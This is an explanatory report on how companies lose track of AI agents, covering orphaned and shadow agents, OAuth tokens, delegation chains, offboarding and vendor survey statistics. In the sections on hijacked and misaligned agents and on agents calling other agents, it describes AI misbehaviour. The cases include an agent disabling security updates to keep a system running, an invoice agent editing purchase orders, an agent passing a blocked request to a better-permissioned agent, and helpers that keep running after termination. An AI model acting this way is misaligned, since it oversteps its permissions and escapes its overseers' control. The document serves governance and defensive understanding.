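# When organisations lose control of their own AI agents, and whether this leads to larger failures

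## What does it mean for a company to lose control of its AI agents?

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop with tools. It plans a task, acts on other computer systems, observes the result and continues. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers and do routine office work, and many have standing access to email, files and financial records. A company loses control of an agent when nobody there can find it, follow what it does, take responsibility for it, switch it off or repair what it has done. Any one of these failures is enough to cause trouble, and each can happen without an attack or odd behaviour by the model.

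A company can lose control of an agent in an ordinary way, as in this hypothetical case. A finance analyst at a wholesaler builds an agent to reconcile invoices. Each morning it reads the mailbox where suppliers send their bills, compares each bill with the purchase order in the accounts system, marks the matching ones as ready for payment and writes to the supplier about the others. The agent works well for eight months, and then the analyst takes a job elsewhere. The company closes her login and collects her laptop, but the agent keeps processing invoices because it runs on a rented server and has its own access to the mailbox and accounts system.

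### What the analyst built

A language model by itself takes in text and produces text. Developers make it into an agent by surrounding it with other software. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written for the Australian government, calls the central piece of this software the harness. The harness turns the model's output into actions and feeds the outcome of each action back to the model. Further software, the scaffold, supplies particular tools and services, such as a memory or a database connection.

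To process a single invoice, the harness sends the model the analyst's instructions and the text of a supplier's email. The model returns a request for purchase order 4471. The harness recognises this as a tool call, fetches the order from the accounts system and adds it to the text. The goods and prices match, but the invoice includes a delivery charge that isn't in the order. The model then returns a request to approve the invoice or query the charge, and the harness carries it out. This loop continues until the model's output marks the job as finished.

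A conventional script would need a rule about delivery charges. The analyst wrote only a general instruction to approve bills that agree in substance, so the model's output determines whatever the instruction leaves open, and the result may differ from one day to the next. When Reid and colleagues write that an agent "plans", they mean that it produces the kind of output people associate with planning, and they imply nothing about whether it has understanding or intent.

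*Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) distinguishes agents, which act, from earlier tools such as chatbots, which answer. It defines an agent as any software that connects to a language model, runs a loop that turns the model's output into actions, and has tools that act on its surroundings. Both a commercial coding assistant and a home-made script of a few dozen lines fit this definition. An analyst who writes such a script may not have bought or installed anything, so the company's usual software inventories may show little trace of it.

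### Keys, tokens and standing access

An agent's access depends on its credentials, the passwords, keys or tokens that let it act on a system. When the analyst connected the agent to the suppliers' mailbox, she clicked "allow" on the mail service's consent screen, and the service issued a token, a string of characters that the harness attaches to every request. In the accounts system, she created a service account, an account for software instead of a person, and copied its key into the agent's settings. Security staff call such accounts and credentials non-human identities. Each of these setups creates an integration, a standing connection through which one piece of software acts inside another.

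In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how three older ideas from identity management apply to agents. Identification establishes which agent is making a request, authentication proves that identity, and authorisation determines what the agent may do. They also want each agent linked to a specific human user, so that somebody remains accountable for what the software does. The wholesaler's systems check the token and the key, but not whether the woman who obtained them still works there.

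The usual rule for limiting access is least privilege, which gives an agent only the access its task needs. Booth and colleagues point out that nobody can fully predict at the start which actions an agent will need. It is then easier to grant too much access. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with its American, British, Canadian and New Zealand counterparts, gives the example of an email assistant with write access to any inbox.

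### Five abilities

For a company, controlling an AI agent means being able to know that it exists, see what it does, name who is responsible for it, stop it, and undo its effects. A company can lack any one of these five abilities even when it has the means for the other four.

A company can't control an agent that nobody knows about, even if the accounts system logs every approval, the analyst's name is still in the agent's settings, an administrator could delete the service account in a minute and the suppliers would return any overpayment. Canale and Soulis make a similar point about research on agent security. That research concentrates on what an attacker can make an agent do, which presupposes that the organisation knows which agents run where.

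A company may know about an agent but be unable to see what it does. If the analyst had given the agent her own login, the accounts system would record its approvals under her name, mixed in with those she made by hand. More logging only partly helps. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that an agent's long chains of reasoning produce large, repetitive logs that people struggle to get anything useful from, and that agents can work faster than people can monitor them.

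An agent can be left without an owner even when its technical controls work. It is on a list, its logs are clear and its off switch works, but after the analyst leaves, neither finance nor IT takes it over. Reid and colleagues hold that each agent needs an identifiable party who answers for its actions, for the business process it carries out and for the limits on it. This is partly so that someone can be held to blame, but also because an agent "stores the instruction, not the purpose", as *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) puts it. Suppose the analyst told the agent to accept price differences of up to 3 per cent because one large supplier was changing its price list that spring. Once spring is over and she has left, nobody who remains knows that the allowance was temporary.

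Organisations sometimes give several agents the same key, which the Australian guidance criticises because it makes theft easier. Sharing a key also makes an agent harder to stop. If the invoice agent shares its key with the software that prepares the payroll, cancelling the key halts both, so a finance director may let the agent run until the end of the month even while knowing exactly what it is doing.

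Control also includes being able to undo what an agent has done. A new owner might notice a mistake and stop the agent within the hour, but by then it has written to forty suppliers and released a batch of payments. *Revisable by Design* (2026) sorts actions into four kinds, according to whether and how they can be undone. Some, such as looking up an order, change nothing outside the agent and need no repair. An action is reversible if a second action can restore the previous state exactly, as when the owner removes a "ready for payment" mark before the payment run. It is compensable if it has no exact inverse but a follow-up leaves things acceptable, as when a correction follows a mistaken email. It is irreversible if no remedy exists or the remedy costs too much, which is probably true of a payment to a supplier that has since gone bankrupt.

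The same mistake can move from one class to another over time. In controlled experiments with files, databases and web browsers, *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) found that recovery depended partly on whether the software had saved the earlier state and what had changed since. The paper also gives draft reversibility ratings for 536 tools that agents can call. For 118 of the 481 tools where a comparison was possible, the labels supplied with the tools implied a different rating. This shows that a company can't yet tell from a tool's label whether a mistake made with it can be repaired, though it doesn't show that a quarter of the labels are wrong, because the ratings are only drafts.

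Few agents provide a way to undo what they have done. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep a memory and run continuously, lists rollback as the rarest capability among the systems it covers. Even fewer systems can reverse effects in the outside world, such as a payment or a deletion.

### Who is able to act, and in time

Rosenbacke and colleagues, who write mainly about the laboratories that build the most capable AI systems, reach a similar list in a different way. They define control as the capacity of identifiable people and institutions to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision behind it, and prevent or interrupt the action while this can still change the outcome, with accountability for those who fail to do so. They separate technical control, which is whether anyone can monitor, constrain or stop the system, from institutional control, which is whether identifiable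 people have the information, authority, independence and time to decide to do so. Institutional control depends on technical control, but a system can have a working off switch that nobody is in a position to use.

Most of this matches the five abilities, with two differences. Rosenbacke and colleagues do not list knowledge that the system exists, presumably because a laboratory deciding whether to release a model already knows about it. They cover this separately by proposing a register in which every agent has a named owner, a one-line purpose, no more permissions than that purpose needs, and an expiry date. They also include the power to challenge, which the five abilities leave out. A clerk at the wholesaler may notice strange approvals but have no standing to get the agent switched off. If an administrator two departments away could delete the account, the company can still stop the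 agent in a technical sense, but not in the sense Rosenbacke and colleagues use. Their sense seems better for judging real companies, so "able to stop it" should mean that a particular person has the knowledge, the authority and enough time to do so.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control differently, as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Control in this sense exists at different levels, so losing it at a low level need not mean losing it higher up. The wholesaler could lack all five abilities over its invoice agent and still pay its suppliers correctly, which is what it cares about. This is a fair warning against treating every loss of control over an agent as a disaster. But the definition also requires a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, and it excludes success by chance. A company with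 no means of noticing wrong payments therefore lacks control, even if all its payments so far have been right.

### Shadow agents, orphaned agents and sprawl

People who manage corporate software use three overlapping terms for agents that have slipped out of control or are likely to.

A shadow agent is one that somebody set up without the approval or knowledge of those responsible for IT and security. The term comes from "shadow IT", an older name for any technology that staff use without the IT department's approval. An orphaned agent is one that still runs, or still holds access, after its owner or purpose has gone. NHIMG's *Orphaned Agent*, a glossary entry on an industry training site, defines such an agent by the lack of anyone clearly responsible for reviewing it or withdrawing its access, even though it may work correctly.

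The two conditions are independent, as the vendor Obsidian Security points out. If the IT department approved the invoice agent, it became orphaned when the analyst left but was never a shadow agent. If she told nobody about it, it was a shadow agent from the start and became orphaned as well when she left.

Agent sprawl is growth in the number of agents beyond what an organisation can list and oversee. IBM, which sells software for managing agents, stresses that approved agents also add to sprawl when teams deploy them without coordination, and that sprawl often happens because old agents are not retired. Banning unapproved agents would therefore not prevent sprawl, since a company could approve every agent individually and still end up with more than its staff can follow.

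### Hijacked, misused and misaligned agents

Three other problems go by the same name in casual use, and they have different causes and remedies.

One case is takeover by an outsider. The Australian guidance describes a procurement agent with broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent relies on, inherits the agent's access, and uses it to alter contracts and approve payments. Security specialists call this pattern a "confused deputy", because a trusted program uses its authority on behalf of someone who has none. Here the attacker controls the agent. Weak organisational control makes the attack worse, because the logs show a trusted identity doing permitted things and nobody is watching closely enough to object. But a company can also lose track of an agent that no attacker has touched.

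Misuse by an insider is a different case. In another of the guidance's scenarios, an employee asks a software-update agent to install a security patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it. At the wholesaler, a dishonest colleague might have the invoice agent approve bills from a company he owns. The agent would be following instructions, and the fault would lie with the colleague and whoever let the agent take orders from him.

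The last is misalignment, in which a system pursues aims that its developers or users did not intend. The guidance gives the example of an agent told to keep a system running as much as possible, which disables security updates because they require restarts. An invoice agent with the goal of reducing mismatches might start editing the purchase orders. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) separates misalignment from loss of control, because a misaligned system may still be under control if the safety measures around it are good enough. The paper also holds that a perfectly aligned system stays controllable, but it is written from the standpoint of the model's developer. A company that runs an aligned agent can still lose control of it. The invoice agent may do exactly what the analyst wanted, but after she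 leaves there may be nobody who can account for it or turn it off.

AI safety researchers use "loss of control" to mean something far more serious. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment backed by more than 30 countries, defines it as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. However, in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) found no agreed definition and propose several degrees of loss of control. An administrator who came across the invoice agent could probably shut it down quickly, so it is unclear whether the two problems are connected or only share a name.

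## How does a company lose track of an agent?

The wholesaler's invoice agent was orphaned when the analyst left, but the company had been losing control of it since the day she built it. Suppose she told nobody in IT, gave the agent access to the suppliers' mailbox under her own name, and connected it to two more systems over the following months. Each step saved time, and none looked risky.

### Creation without a record

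The analyst needed only an account with a model provider and a free afternoon to set up an agent. By contrast, a new employee can't start work until someone has opened a personnel file and someone else has opened an account, and engineers who put an ordinary program on a company server usually follow a release process that leaves a record. Reid and colleagues, who consulted companies about their use of agents in 2026, judge the technical barrier so low that anyone can deploy one. Suppliers are also building agents into everyday office software, so non-technical staff get them by default.

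*Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (Oswal and Cadeddu, 2026) names three properties of agents that defeat controls designed for staff and ordinary software. First, an agent may exist only for a single task, so people either skip the rule that they must register it or find registration so slow that they run the agent somewhere else. Second, agents choose their actions at run time. An engineer can list what an ordinary program might do by reading its code, but the invoice agent's code shows only which tools the model can call, not when it will call them or with what amounts and recipients. Third, nobody sets up a place for the agent in advance, and the security team discovers it later.

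Agents are hard to find because the evidence is scattered across source code, records of running programs and lists of issued credentials, which often don't match. An agent that exists only in code is harmless, but a running program whose credential appears in no known code is more worrying, and Oswal and Cadeddu recommend that security teams look for such mismatches. Both work for a vendor, Aurite AI, and they argue for their design without reporting measured results. The invoice agent ran for months and the company still missed it, which suggests that agents don't have to be short-lived to go unnoticed.

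Automatic registration doesn't necessarily help. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting models to tools and data, has relied on a method that lets any program register itself with a server and receive credentials. In *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops online identity standards, South (2025) warns that this method produces large numbers of anonymous clients. The server may have a complete list of the programs that connect to it but nothing linking any of them to a developer or a company.

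### How an agent borrows access

When the analyst clicked "allow", she used OAuth 2.0, a common standard for letting one program act inside another on a person's behalf. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) describes the practice that OAuth replaced, in which people gave outside programs their passwords. Each program then had far more access than it needed, and the only way to shut it out was to change the password, which shut out every other program too.

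OAuth replaces the password with a token. The agent's software sends the analyst to the mail provider's authorisation server, which issues tokens. She logs in, reviews the access the software requests and approves it. The server then issues an access token with a scope and a lifetime. The scope lists the kinds of action the token permits, such as reading and sending mail. The lifetime may be as short as an hour. Each time the agent uses the token, the mail service checks that the token is still valid and covers the action.

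An agent that works every morning for months needs access for longer than the hour an access token lasts, so the authorisation server can also issue a refresh token. The agent's software exchanges this for a new access token whenever the old one expires, without the analyst having to be present. A short lifetime limits what a thief can do with a stolen access token, but it doesn't end the agent's permission.

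Scopes also limit an agent only coarsely. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) describes them as approval for static actions, whereas an agent's next action depends on what it has just read. The analyst approved "send mail" expecting the agent to send price queries, but the token allows it to send any message to any address.

The permission lasts until somebody revokes it. *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) defines how a program tells the authorisation server that it no longer needs a token, for instance because the user has uninstalled the program. This was partly to prevent the abuse of "abandoned tokens". But the program itself has to send this request, and the invoice agent hasn't, because nobody has uninstalled it. The analyst or the mail provider could also cancel the permission, but she has no reason to think of it and the provider has no sign that anything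 is wrong. Closing her login may also cancel it, depending on the provider.

### Whose name is in the log

Whether a company can later tell who did something depends on what the agent's token contains. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, a standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, lets a program swap one token for another and distinguishes impersonation from delegation. Under impersonation, the new token identifies only the person, so any service that receives it treats the agent as that person. Under delegation, the token identifies both the person whose authority it carries and, in a field called "act", the agent using it. Whoever runs the authorisation server decides which kind to issue.

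An impersonating token therefore makes the mail service log the agent's messages under the analyst's name, as a borrowed login would. South reports that services often record agents' actions this way. If one of the messages reveals a competitor's prices, investigators will start with the analyst, who never saw it.

A shared service account causes the opposite problem, because the log contains the name of an account that several programs use, such as "finance-automation", but no person's name. Reid and colleagues describe a related gap, in which an agent serves a whole department under its own identity but nobody records who in the department requested each task.

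Companies do all of these things, often at once. Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* reports a January 2026 survey of 228 IT and security professionals by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association. Of the respondents, 43 per cent said their organisation ran agents under shared or generic service accounts, 31 per cent said it let agents operate under a human user's identity, and 36 per cent said it gave agents their own identities. The answers overlap, so the same company may have clear logs for one agent and useless logs for another.

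### More tools, and steps that combine badly

In her third month with the agent, the analyst gives it access to the folder of supplier contracts so it can check agreed prices. In the fifth month, she connects it to a tool server that a colleague runs. Nobody reviews either change, because the agent is already working and each addition is small.

The tool server may give the agent more access than she intended. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) point out in *AI Identity* that an agent authenticated to an MCP server can generally use every tool on it, with no separate check for each one. If the colleague adds a tool for changing suppliers' bank details, the invoice agent can call it the same day without anyone having decided that it should.

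Even a careful review of each permission would miss risks that arise when an agent combines them. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) gives the example of an agent that may read a database and send email. Either action is harmless by itself, but an email to an outsider straight after a read of confidential records may be a leak. At the wholesaler, the agent has permission to read contracts and write to suppliers, so it might read that one supplier has agreed a discount and then quote the lower price in a query to that supplier's rival.

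Ordinary access control can't catch this because it allows or refuses each action based only on the agent and the action it requests. Kaptein and colleagues argue for a rule that also considers the steps the agent has taken so far and the state of the organisation, and returns the probability that the action would break a policy. The number of combinations of tools also grows faster than the number of tools. An agent with ten tools has 90 ordered pairs of different tools, and an eleventh tool adds another 20. Most pairs are harmless, but a reviewer who approves tools one at a time doesn't check any of them.

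The steps can also be split between agents. Banks separate staff who advise on deals from staff who trade, so that traders don't profit from confidential information. In another of the paper's examples, an agent on the advisory side reads about a pending deal and then gives a task to an agent on the trading side. The trading agent's reply may contain related market information, and the advisory agent then has both that and the deal data. Each agent stays within its permissions, and only someone who could see both agents' steps would notice the breach.

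Human approval only partly solves this problem, because a manager who approves the final email may see an ordinary price query and not know about the contract the agent read ten steps earlier. The paper is conceptual and has no data on how often such combinations occur, so it shows that access control can miss them but not how much harm this causes.

### Agents that call other agents

An agent can also pass work to another agent, which makes it harder to say who authorised the result. In an example from *Overlaying Governance*, a developer gives a job to a coding agent, which hands part of it to a ticketing agent. OAuth's designers did not design it for such chains, and each further handoff needs another token nested inside the last.

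The token exchange standard can record the chain of agents. The "act" field can contain a second "act" field for the previous agent, and so on back to the first. But Jones and colleagues instruct the receiving service to base its decision only on the token's main fields and the current agent, and to treat earlier agents as "informational only". The fields also identify the parties without recording what each one asked for. Suppose the ticketing agent calls a third agent, which releases new software to customers. The token may show that the developer's authority passed through three agents, but not that the developer asked only for a repair, or at which handover the request changed from a repair to a release.

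Permissions should shrink at each handover, a principle called scope attenuation. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) observes that under OAuth, a program requests a scope when it exchanges a token, and nothing in the token's structure prevents it from receiving more than an agent earlier in the chain had. Otsuka and colleagues add that services have no common vocabulary for comparing scopes, so they can't reliably detect when one has widened. They found no production-ready standard that lets every service in a chain trace a request back to the person who started it. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a consistent format, but it is an individual's draft and not yet a standard.

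The confused deputy problem can also arise between a company's own agents, without an attacker. Reid and colleagues describe an agent that lacks permission for an action and sends the request to one that has it. The second agent tends to comply, because developers generally don't train models to question the authority of whoever prompts them. Terminating an agent can also fail to stop its work, because any helpers it started may keep running with nobody in charge of them.

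It is unclear how much of this better engineering would solve. Otsuka and colleagues conclude that engineering alone won't close the gaps in agent identity, while Reid and colleagues hold that mature standards can already link an agent to an accountable person. These positions are closer than they sound, because Reid and colleagues are describing a single organisation that governs all its own agents, and South agrees that current methods work well there. The unsolved cases involve chains of agents or more than one organisation. In mid-2026 Reid and colleagues found few companies deliberately linking agents across departments, and the main exception was coding tools that start their own helpers. A software firm may therefore already face one of the unsolved cases, while the wholesaler mostly has a simpler problem that it could fix with existing tools.

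### The owner leaves

When an employee leaves, the personnel department tells IT, which closes their accounts. Some identity systems now extend this routine to agents. Microsoft's Entra, which manages logins for companies, can give an agent its own identity and a human sponsor who is responsible for it. According to Microsoft's *Manage agent identities in your organization*, if the sponsor leaves, the system reassigns the agent to the sponsor's manager.

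A manager can take over an agent on paper without learning what it is for. Microsoft's *Configure Lifecycle Workflows for Sponsor Mover/Leaver Scenarios* warns that the handover happens silently unless the company has set up notifications. The finance director at the wholesaler could become responsible for five agents this way without having heard of any of them.

The automatic transfer can also fail. Semperis, a security vendor, explains that an agent can end up with no sponsor after someone deletes the sponsor's account. Entra's overview page counts such agents as unmanaged. If an administrator disables the account instead of deleting it, the agent still appears to have an owner and isn't counted as unmanaged. A company could therefore report a named owner for every agent even though some of those owners had left months earlier. None of these controls covers an agent like the analyst's,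 which was never in the directory.

### Retirement that leaves the keys behind

Suppose the wholesaler finally finds the agent and deletes it from the rented server. The agent's service account in the accounts system still exists, and its key still works. Anyone who finds a copy of the key in a backup or an old settings file can approve invoices.

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, ranks improper offboarding first in its 2025 list of non-human identity risks. GitGuardian, a security vendor, explains in its account of the list that teams often remove calls to a service from their code but never switch the service off. They leave that to "someone" in the future, who is probably not the person who set up the service.

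Cancelling a token takes more care than deleting a program. Lodderstedt and colleagues note that revoking a refresh token stops the supply of new access tokens, but existing ones may work until they expire. This is a particular problem with self-contained tokens, which a service can check without contacting the authorisation server. This saves time on every request, but the service may keep accepting a token that the server has cancelled. According to Jones and colleagues, exchanging one token for another creates no tight link between them, so revoking the first does not necessarily cancel the second.

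South therefore argues that a company has to delete an agent's identity as well as revoke its current credentials, and that every connected system has to carry out the deletion. If the identity survives in one system, it can still be used to regain access.

Companies seem to pay much less attention to retiring agents than to earlier stages. In a Cloud Security Alliance survey commissioned by Token Security (2026), 68 per cent of organisations reviewed agents' permissions periodically and 52 per cent had a defined process for creating agents, but only 21 per cent had a formal process for retiring them. Token Security sells products for this problem, which is a reason to be cautious about the individual percentages. The gap between creation and retirement is harder to attribute to the sponsor's interest, since the same respondents answered both questions.

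### How orphans accumulate

Small monthly losses can add up to a large number of orphaned agents. In an invented example, a firm has 1,000 agents with owners. Each month 1.5 per cent of them, or 15, lose their owner. The firm finds new owners for 60 per cent of those, or 9, and the other 6 become orphans. Each month staff also find and retire a fixed share of the existing orphans.

The number of orphaned agents stops growing once staff retire them as fast as new ones arrive. If staff retire 5 per cent of them a month, this happens at 120 orphans, because 5 per cent of 120 is 6, the number that arrive each month. If they retire 25 per cent, it happens at 24.

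In general, let N be the number of owned agents, d the share that lose their owner each month, h the share of those that the firm hands over, and r the share of orphans that staff find and retire each month. If S is the number of orphans now, then next month's number is:

(1 − r) × S + N × d × (1 − h)

The number settles where this equals S:

S = N × d × (1 − h) / r

| Share of orphans retired each month | Orphans after one year, starting from none | Level at which the number settles | Average time before retirement |
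|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 72 | never settles | never retired |
| 5% | 55 | 120 | 20 months |
| 25% | 23 | 24 | 4 months |

A firm with the 5 per cent retirement rate would have 55 orphans after a year, and that number will more than double, so the firm might underestimate the problem at that point. Better handovers also help. Handing over 80 per cent of the agents that lose their owner, instead of 60 per cent, would halve the final number of orphans at either retirement rate.

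The formula assumes that the firm builds replacements to keep 1,000 owned agents, that the rates stay constant, and that an orphan leaves the count only when staff retire it. The least realistic assumption is that staff are equally likely to find every orphan. They are more likely to notice an agent that fails and sends error messages than one that works quietly, which may run for years. If one in five new orphans were impossible to find, 1.2 of these would accumulate each month and the total would keep growing.

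### Why clean-up gets so little effort

The retirement rate is probably low in many companies because removing an agent brings hardly any visible benefit compared with building one. The analyst's colleagues could see the hours she saved, but nobody would have thanked her for spending a day dismantling an agent that still worked. An unused key also costs almost nothing to keep.

In the survey that Help Net Security reported, 43 per cent of organisations said that authentication and credential handling for a typical agent took between one and ten days of engineering work. A developer can instead copy a key from an existing program in minutes, but this makes it harder to work out later which program did what.

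Administrators also have reason to fear breaking something. In Entra, companies create agent identities from templates called blueprints, and one blueprint can serve agents in several organisations. Entradiff, an unofficial log of changes to Microsoft's documentation, records a new warning that disabling a blueprint everywhere can cause related agents in other organisations to fail.

The wholesaler's administrator faces a smaller version of this risk. He finds a service account called "inv-recon-2" and can't tell what depends on it. If he deletes it and suppliers go unpaid on Friday, his name will be in the change log, whereas leaving it alone will probably never cause him any trouble.

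## How common is it, and how good are the figures?

Few outsiders would hear about the wholesaler's invoice agent, and the same is probably true of most agents that companies lose track of. Published figures therefore come mainly from surveys, and companies that sell software for managing agents sponsored most of the 2026 surveys. Some researchers have instead measured exposure directly, by scanning the internet for open servers or searching public code for leaked keys.

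### What companies report about their own agents

In January 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) surveyed 418 IT and security professionals online for Token Security. In the past year, 82 per cent had discovered agents they hadn't known about, and 41 per cent had done so more than once. Yet 68 per cent reported high confidence in their visibility into agents. The unknown agents turned up most often in internal automation and scripting tools, where a home-made script like the analyst's would be.

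The Alliance sees a contradiction between the 82 per cent of respondents who had found unknown agents and the 68 per cent who expressed confidence. At least half the respondents must have given both answers, but some of their confidence may be deserved, because a company that searches well will find more unknown agents than one that never looks. The 18 per cent who found none may include companies that didn't search. The press release's headline, that 82 per cent of enterprises "have" unknown agents, goes further than the survey, which recorded past discoveries.

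Many organisations also struggle to see what their agents do. The Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) reports that 68 per cent of 228 respondents couldn't clearly tell an agent's actions from a person's. The Alliance ran this survey, which also produced the earlier figures on shared accounts, for the vendor Aembit. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, ran a larger and newer survey of 2,800 security executives and practitioners in ten countries. Riley (2026), in *Palo Alto Networks report finds organizations struggle to track and secure AI*, reports that 40 per cent could not reconstruct what an agent had done and 53 per cent logged agents' activity under a developer's identity or token.

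Help Net Security also reports that 15 per cent of respondents to the Aembit survey were unsure who answers for an agent's unintended action. A June survey for Gravitee, which sells agent management software, found that only 7 per cent of organisations had named a single person accountable for their agents' behaviour (Mitchell, 2026, *Millions of AI agents are running unsupervised, survey warns*). But the other 93 per cent could include companies that give each agent its own owner, which is arguably better.

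VentureBeat, a technology news site, asked 107 enterprises how they limit what agents spend on model use. *One in five enterprises can't stop a runaway AI agent's spending* (Plumb, 2026) reports that 21 per cent only checked spending afterwards and could not cut it off in real time. With 107 respondents, even a random sample would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way. The question was about spending, so a company in this group might still be able to stop an agent by cancelling its key after someone read the logs.

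A survey of 1,754 senior executives in 25 countries by the consultancy EY, reported in GameBusiness.jp's *AIエージェントの問題やニアミス、99％の組織が経験* (2026), found that 6 per cent of organisations were prepared to notice a problem with an agent, stop the agent and restore the earlier state. Requiring all three abilities is bound to give a low figure, because an organisation that lacks any one of them counts as unprepared.

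### Sponsors, samples and wording

Token Security and Aembit each paid for their survey and wrote the questions with the Alliance's analysts. Both companies sell products for the problems their surveys found. The Alliance's staff analysed the answers, so the sponsors probably influenced the choice of questions more than the results. The surveys included many questions about gaps and few about how often agents run for a year without trouble.

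The Alliance describes its respondents as IT and security professionals from organisations of various sizes and locations, and does not mention random selection. People who already worry about agents have more reason to fill in such a questionnaire. Each respondent also answers for a whole organisation, including departments they may know little about. An "unsure" answer may therefore mean that nobody in the organisation knows, or only that the respondent doesn't.

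Small changes in a survey question's wording can reverse the result. In the Aembit survey, 74 per cent agreed that agents often receive more access than they need. *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) reports a survey of 202 technology and security leaders by the research firm Enterprise Management Associates (EMA) for Cequence Security. It asked about the respondents' own agents, and 94 per cent were at least somewhat confident that these did not have too much access. Only about a third of the same respondents applied least privilege to agents, so there is reason to doubt their confidence. But the 74 per cent figure also reflects opinion, and nobody checked it against actual permissions.

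The meaning of "agent" also varies. In VentureBeat's survey, 35 per cent of respondents said that no more than a quarter of their systems were true multi-step agents and that most of the rest were basic assistants. A respondent who counts every chatbot will report more agents, and more unknown ones, than one who counts only software that takes actions.

Most of these surveys also count organisations without recording how many agents each one has. A company that found one forgotten script contributes as much to the 82 per cent as a company that found a thousand. An earlier survey that the Cloud Security Alliance ran for another security vendor, Zenity, gives slightly more detail. In that survey, *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026), 54 per cent of organisations reported between 1 and 100 unsanctioned agents. That range is still too wide to separate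 a minor lapse from a serious one.

Sponsors sometimes exaggerate the results further. In the Zenity survey, 53 per cent of organisations had seen agents exceed their intended permissions, and 8 per cent said their agents never did. Zenity's chief executive then described violations as routine for nine in ten organisations, a figure that counts every organisation that didn't answer "never".

### Why incident rates range from 13 to 99 per cent

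The Zenity survey found that 47 per cent of organisations had experienced a security incident involving an AI agent in the past year. The Token Security survey, run by the same body a few months later, put the figure at 65 per cent. If both had used random samples, each figure would have a margin of error of about five points either way, so chance alone would be unlikely to produce an 18-point gap.

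Respondents to the two surveys were counting different things. Token Security's *65 percent of enterprises have already experienced AI agent security incidents* describes an incident as one involving "an AI agent or autonomous workflow", and the second term may include scheduled scripts and other automation that the Zenity wording leaves out. The surveys also looked back over different periods. The Alliance collected the Zenity answers in September and November 2025 and the Token Security answers in January 2026, and companies may have added many agents in between. Different people also answered, and nobody can tell how much of the gap each of these differences explains. The two figures therefore can't show that incidents rose by more than a third in a few months.

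Counted events vary even more in seriousness. Zenity's *Enterprise AI Security Report* (2026) gives the example of a procurement agent that should only research suppliers but sends one of them a real request for a quote. The agent has acted outside its scope, but the likely result is minor embarrassment. In the EMA survey, 65 per cent had seen agents act outside their intended scope, but only 29 per cent reported a measurable effect on the organisation, and about 36 per cent had caught a near miss before it did material harm. The last two figures add up to the first, so near misses seem to make up more than half of the 65 per cent.

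In the Token Security survey, by contrast, all reported incidents had a material business impact. Either its respondents had much worse luck or they counted only events that had already done damage as incidents. The press release also reports data exposure at 61 per cent, but does not make clear whether this is a share of all respondents or only of those with an incident. If it is only of those with an incident, the share of all respondents would be about 40 per cent.

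In Gravitee's first survey of the year, which had the broadest security question, 88 per cent of firms said they had "experienced or suspected" a security or data privacy incident related to agents (Gravitee, 2026). That figure counts mistaken suspicions the same as confirmed incidents. ITPro's *Enterprises are adopting agents faster than they can secure and govern them* cites a much lower figure from a 2025 IBM report, in which 13 per cent of organisations had experienced AI-related security breaches. IBM's figure is older and covers AI in general, so it isn't a corrected version of the others.

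| Survey | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| EY, in GameBusiness.jp | Problem or near miss with an agent | 99% |
| Gravitee | Security or privacy incident, experienced or suspected | 88% |
| Cloud Security Alliance for Token Security | Security incident involving an agent or autonomous workflow | 65% |
| EMA, in Mascellino | Agent acting outside its intended scope | 65% |
| Cloud Security Alliance for Zenity | Security incident involving an agent | 47% |
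| EMA, in Mascellino | Agent acting outside its scope, with measurable impact | 29% |
| IBM, in ITPro | AI-related security breach | 13% |

The figures mostly fall as the definition gets narrower, which suggests that much of the disagreement is about definitions.

### How 750 answers became 1.5 million agents

In February 2026, Gravitee announced that 1.5 million agents at large American and British firms were "at risk of going rogue". The polling company Opinion Matters carried out the survey behind the claim. IT Brief UK's *Half of corporate AI agents running without oversight* (2026) gives the sample as 750 senior technology staff, 500 in the United States and 250 in Britain.

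Nobody counted 1.5 million agents. According to CSO Online's *1.5 million AI agents are at risk of going rogue* (2026), Gravitee started from government estimates of how many businesses have at least 250 employees, which are 77,000 in the United States and 8,250 in Britain. The survey gave a mean of 36.9 agents per business. Multiplying these, and then applying the 47 per cent of agents that Gravitee reports as neither monitored nor secured, gives:

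85,250 businesses × 36.9 agents ≈ 3.15 million agents

3.15 million × 0.47 ≈ 1.5 million

Only the business counts in this calculation are official statistics. The 750 respondents are less than 1 per cent of those businesses, so nearly all of the 3.15 million agents belong to firms outside the survey. If those firms had, on average, half as many agents as the surveyed firms, the total would be about 1.6 million, and about 750,000 of them would be unmonitored.

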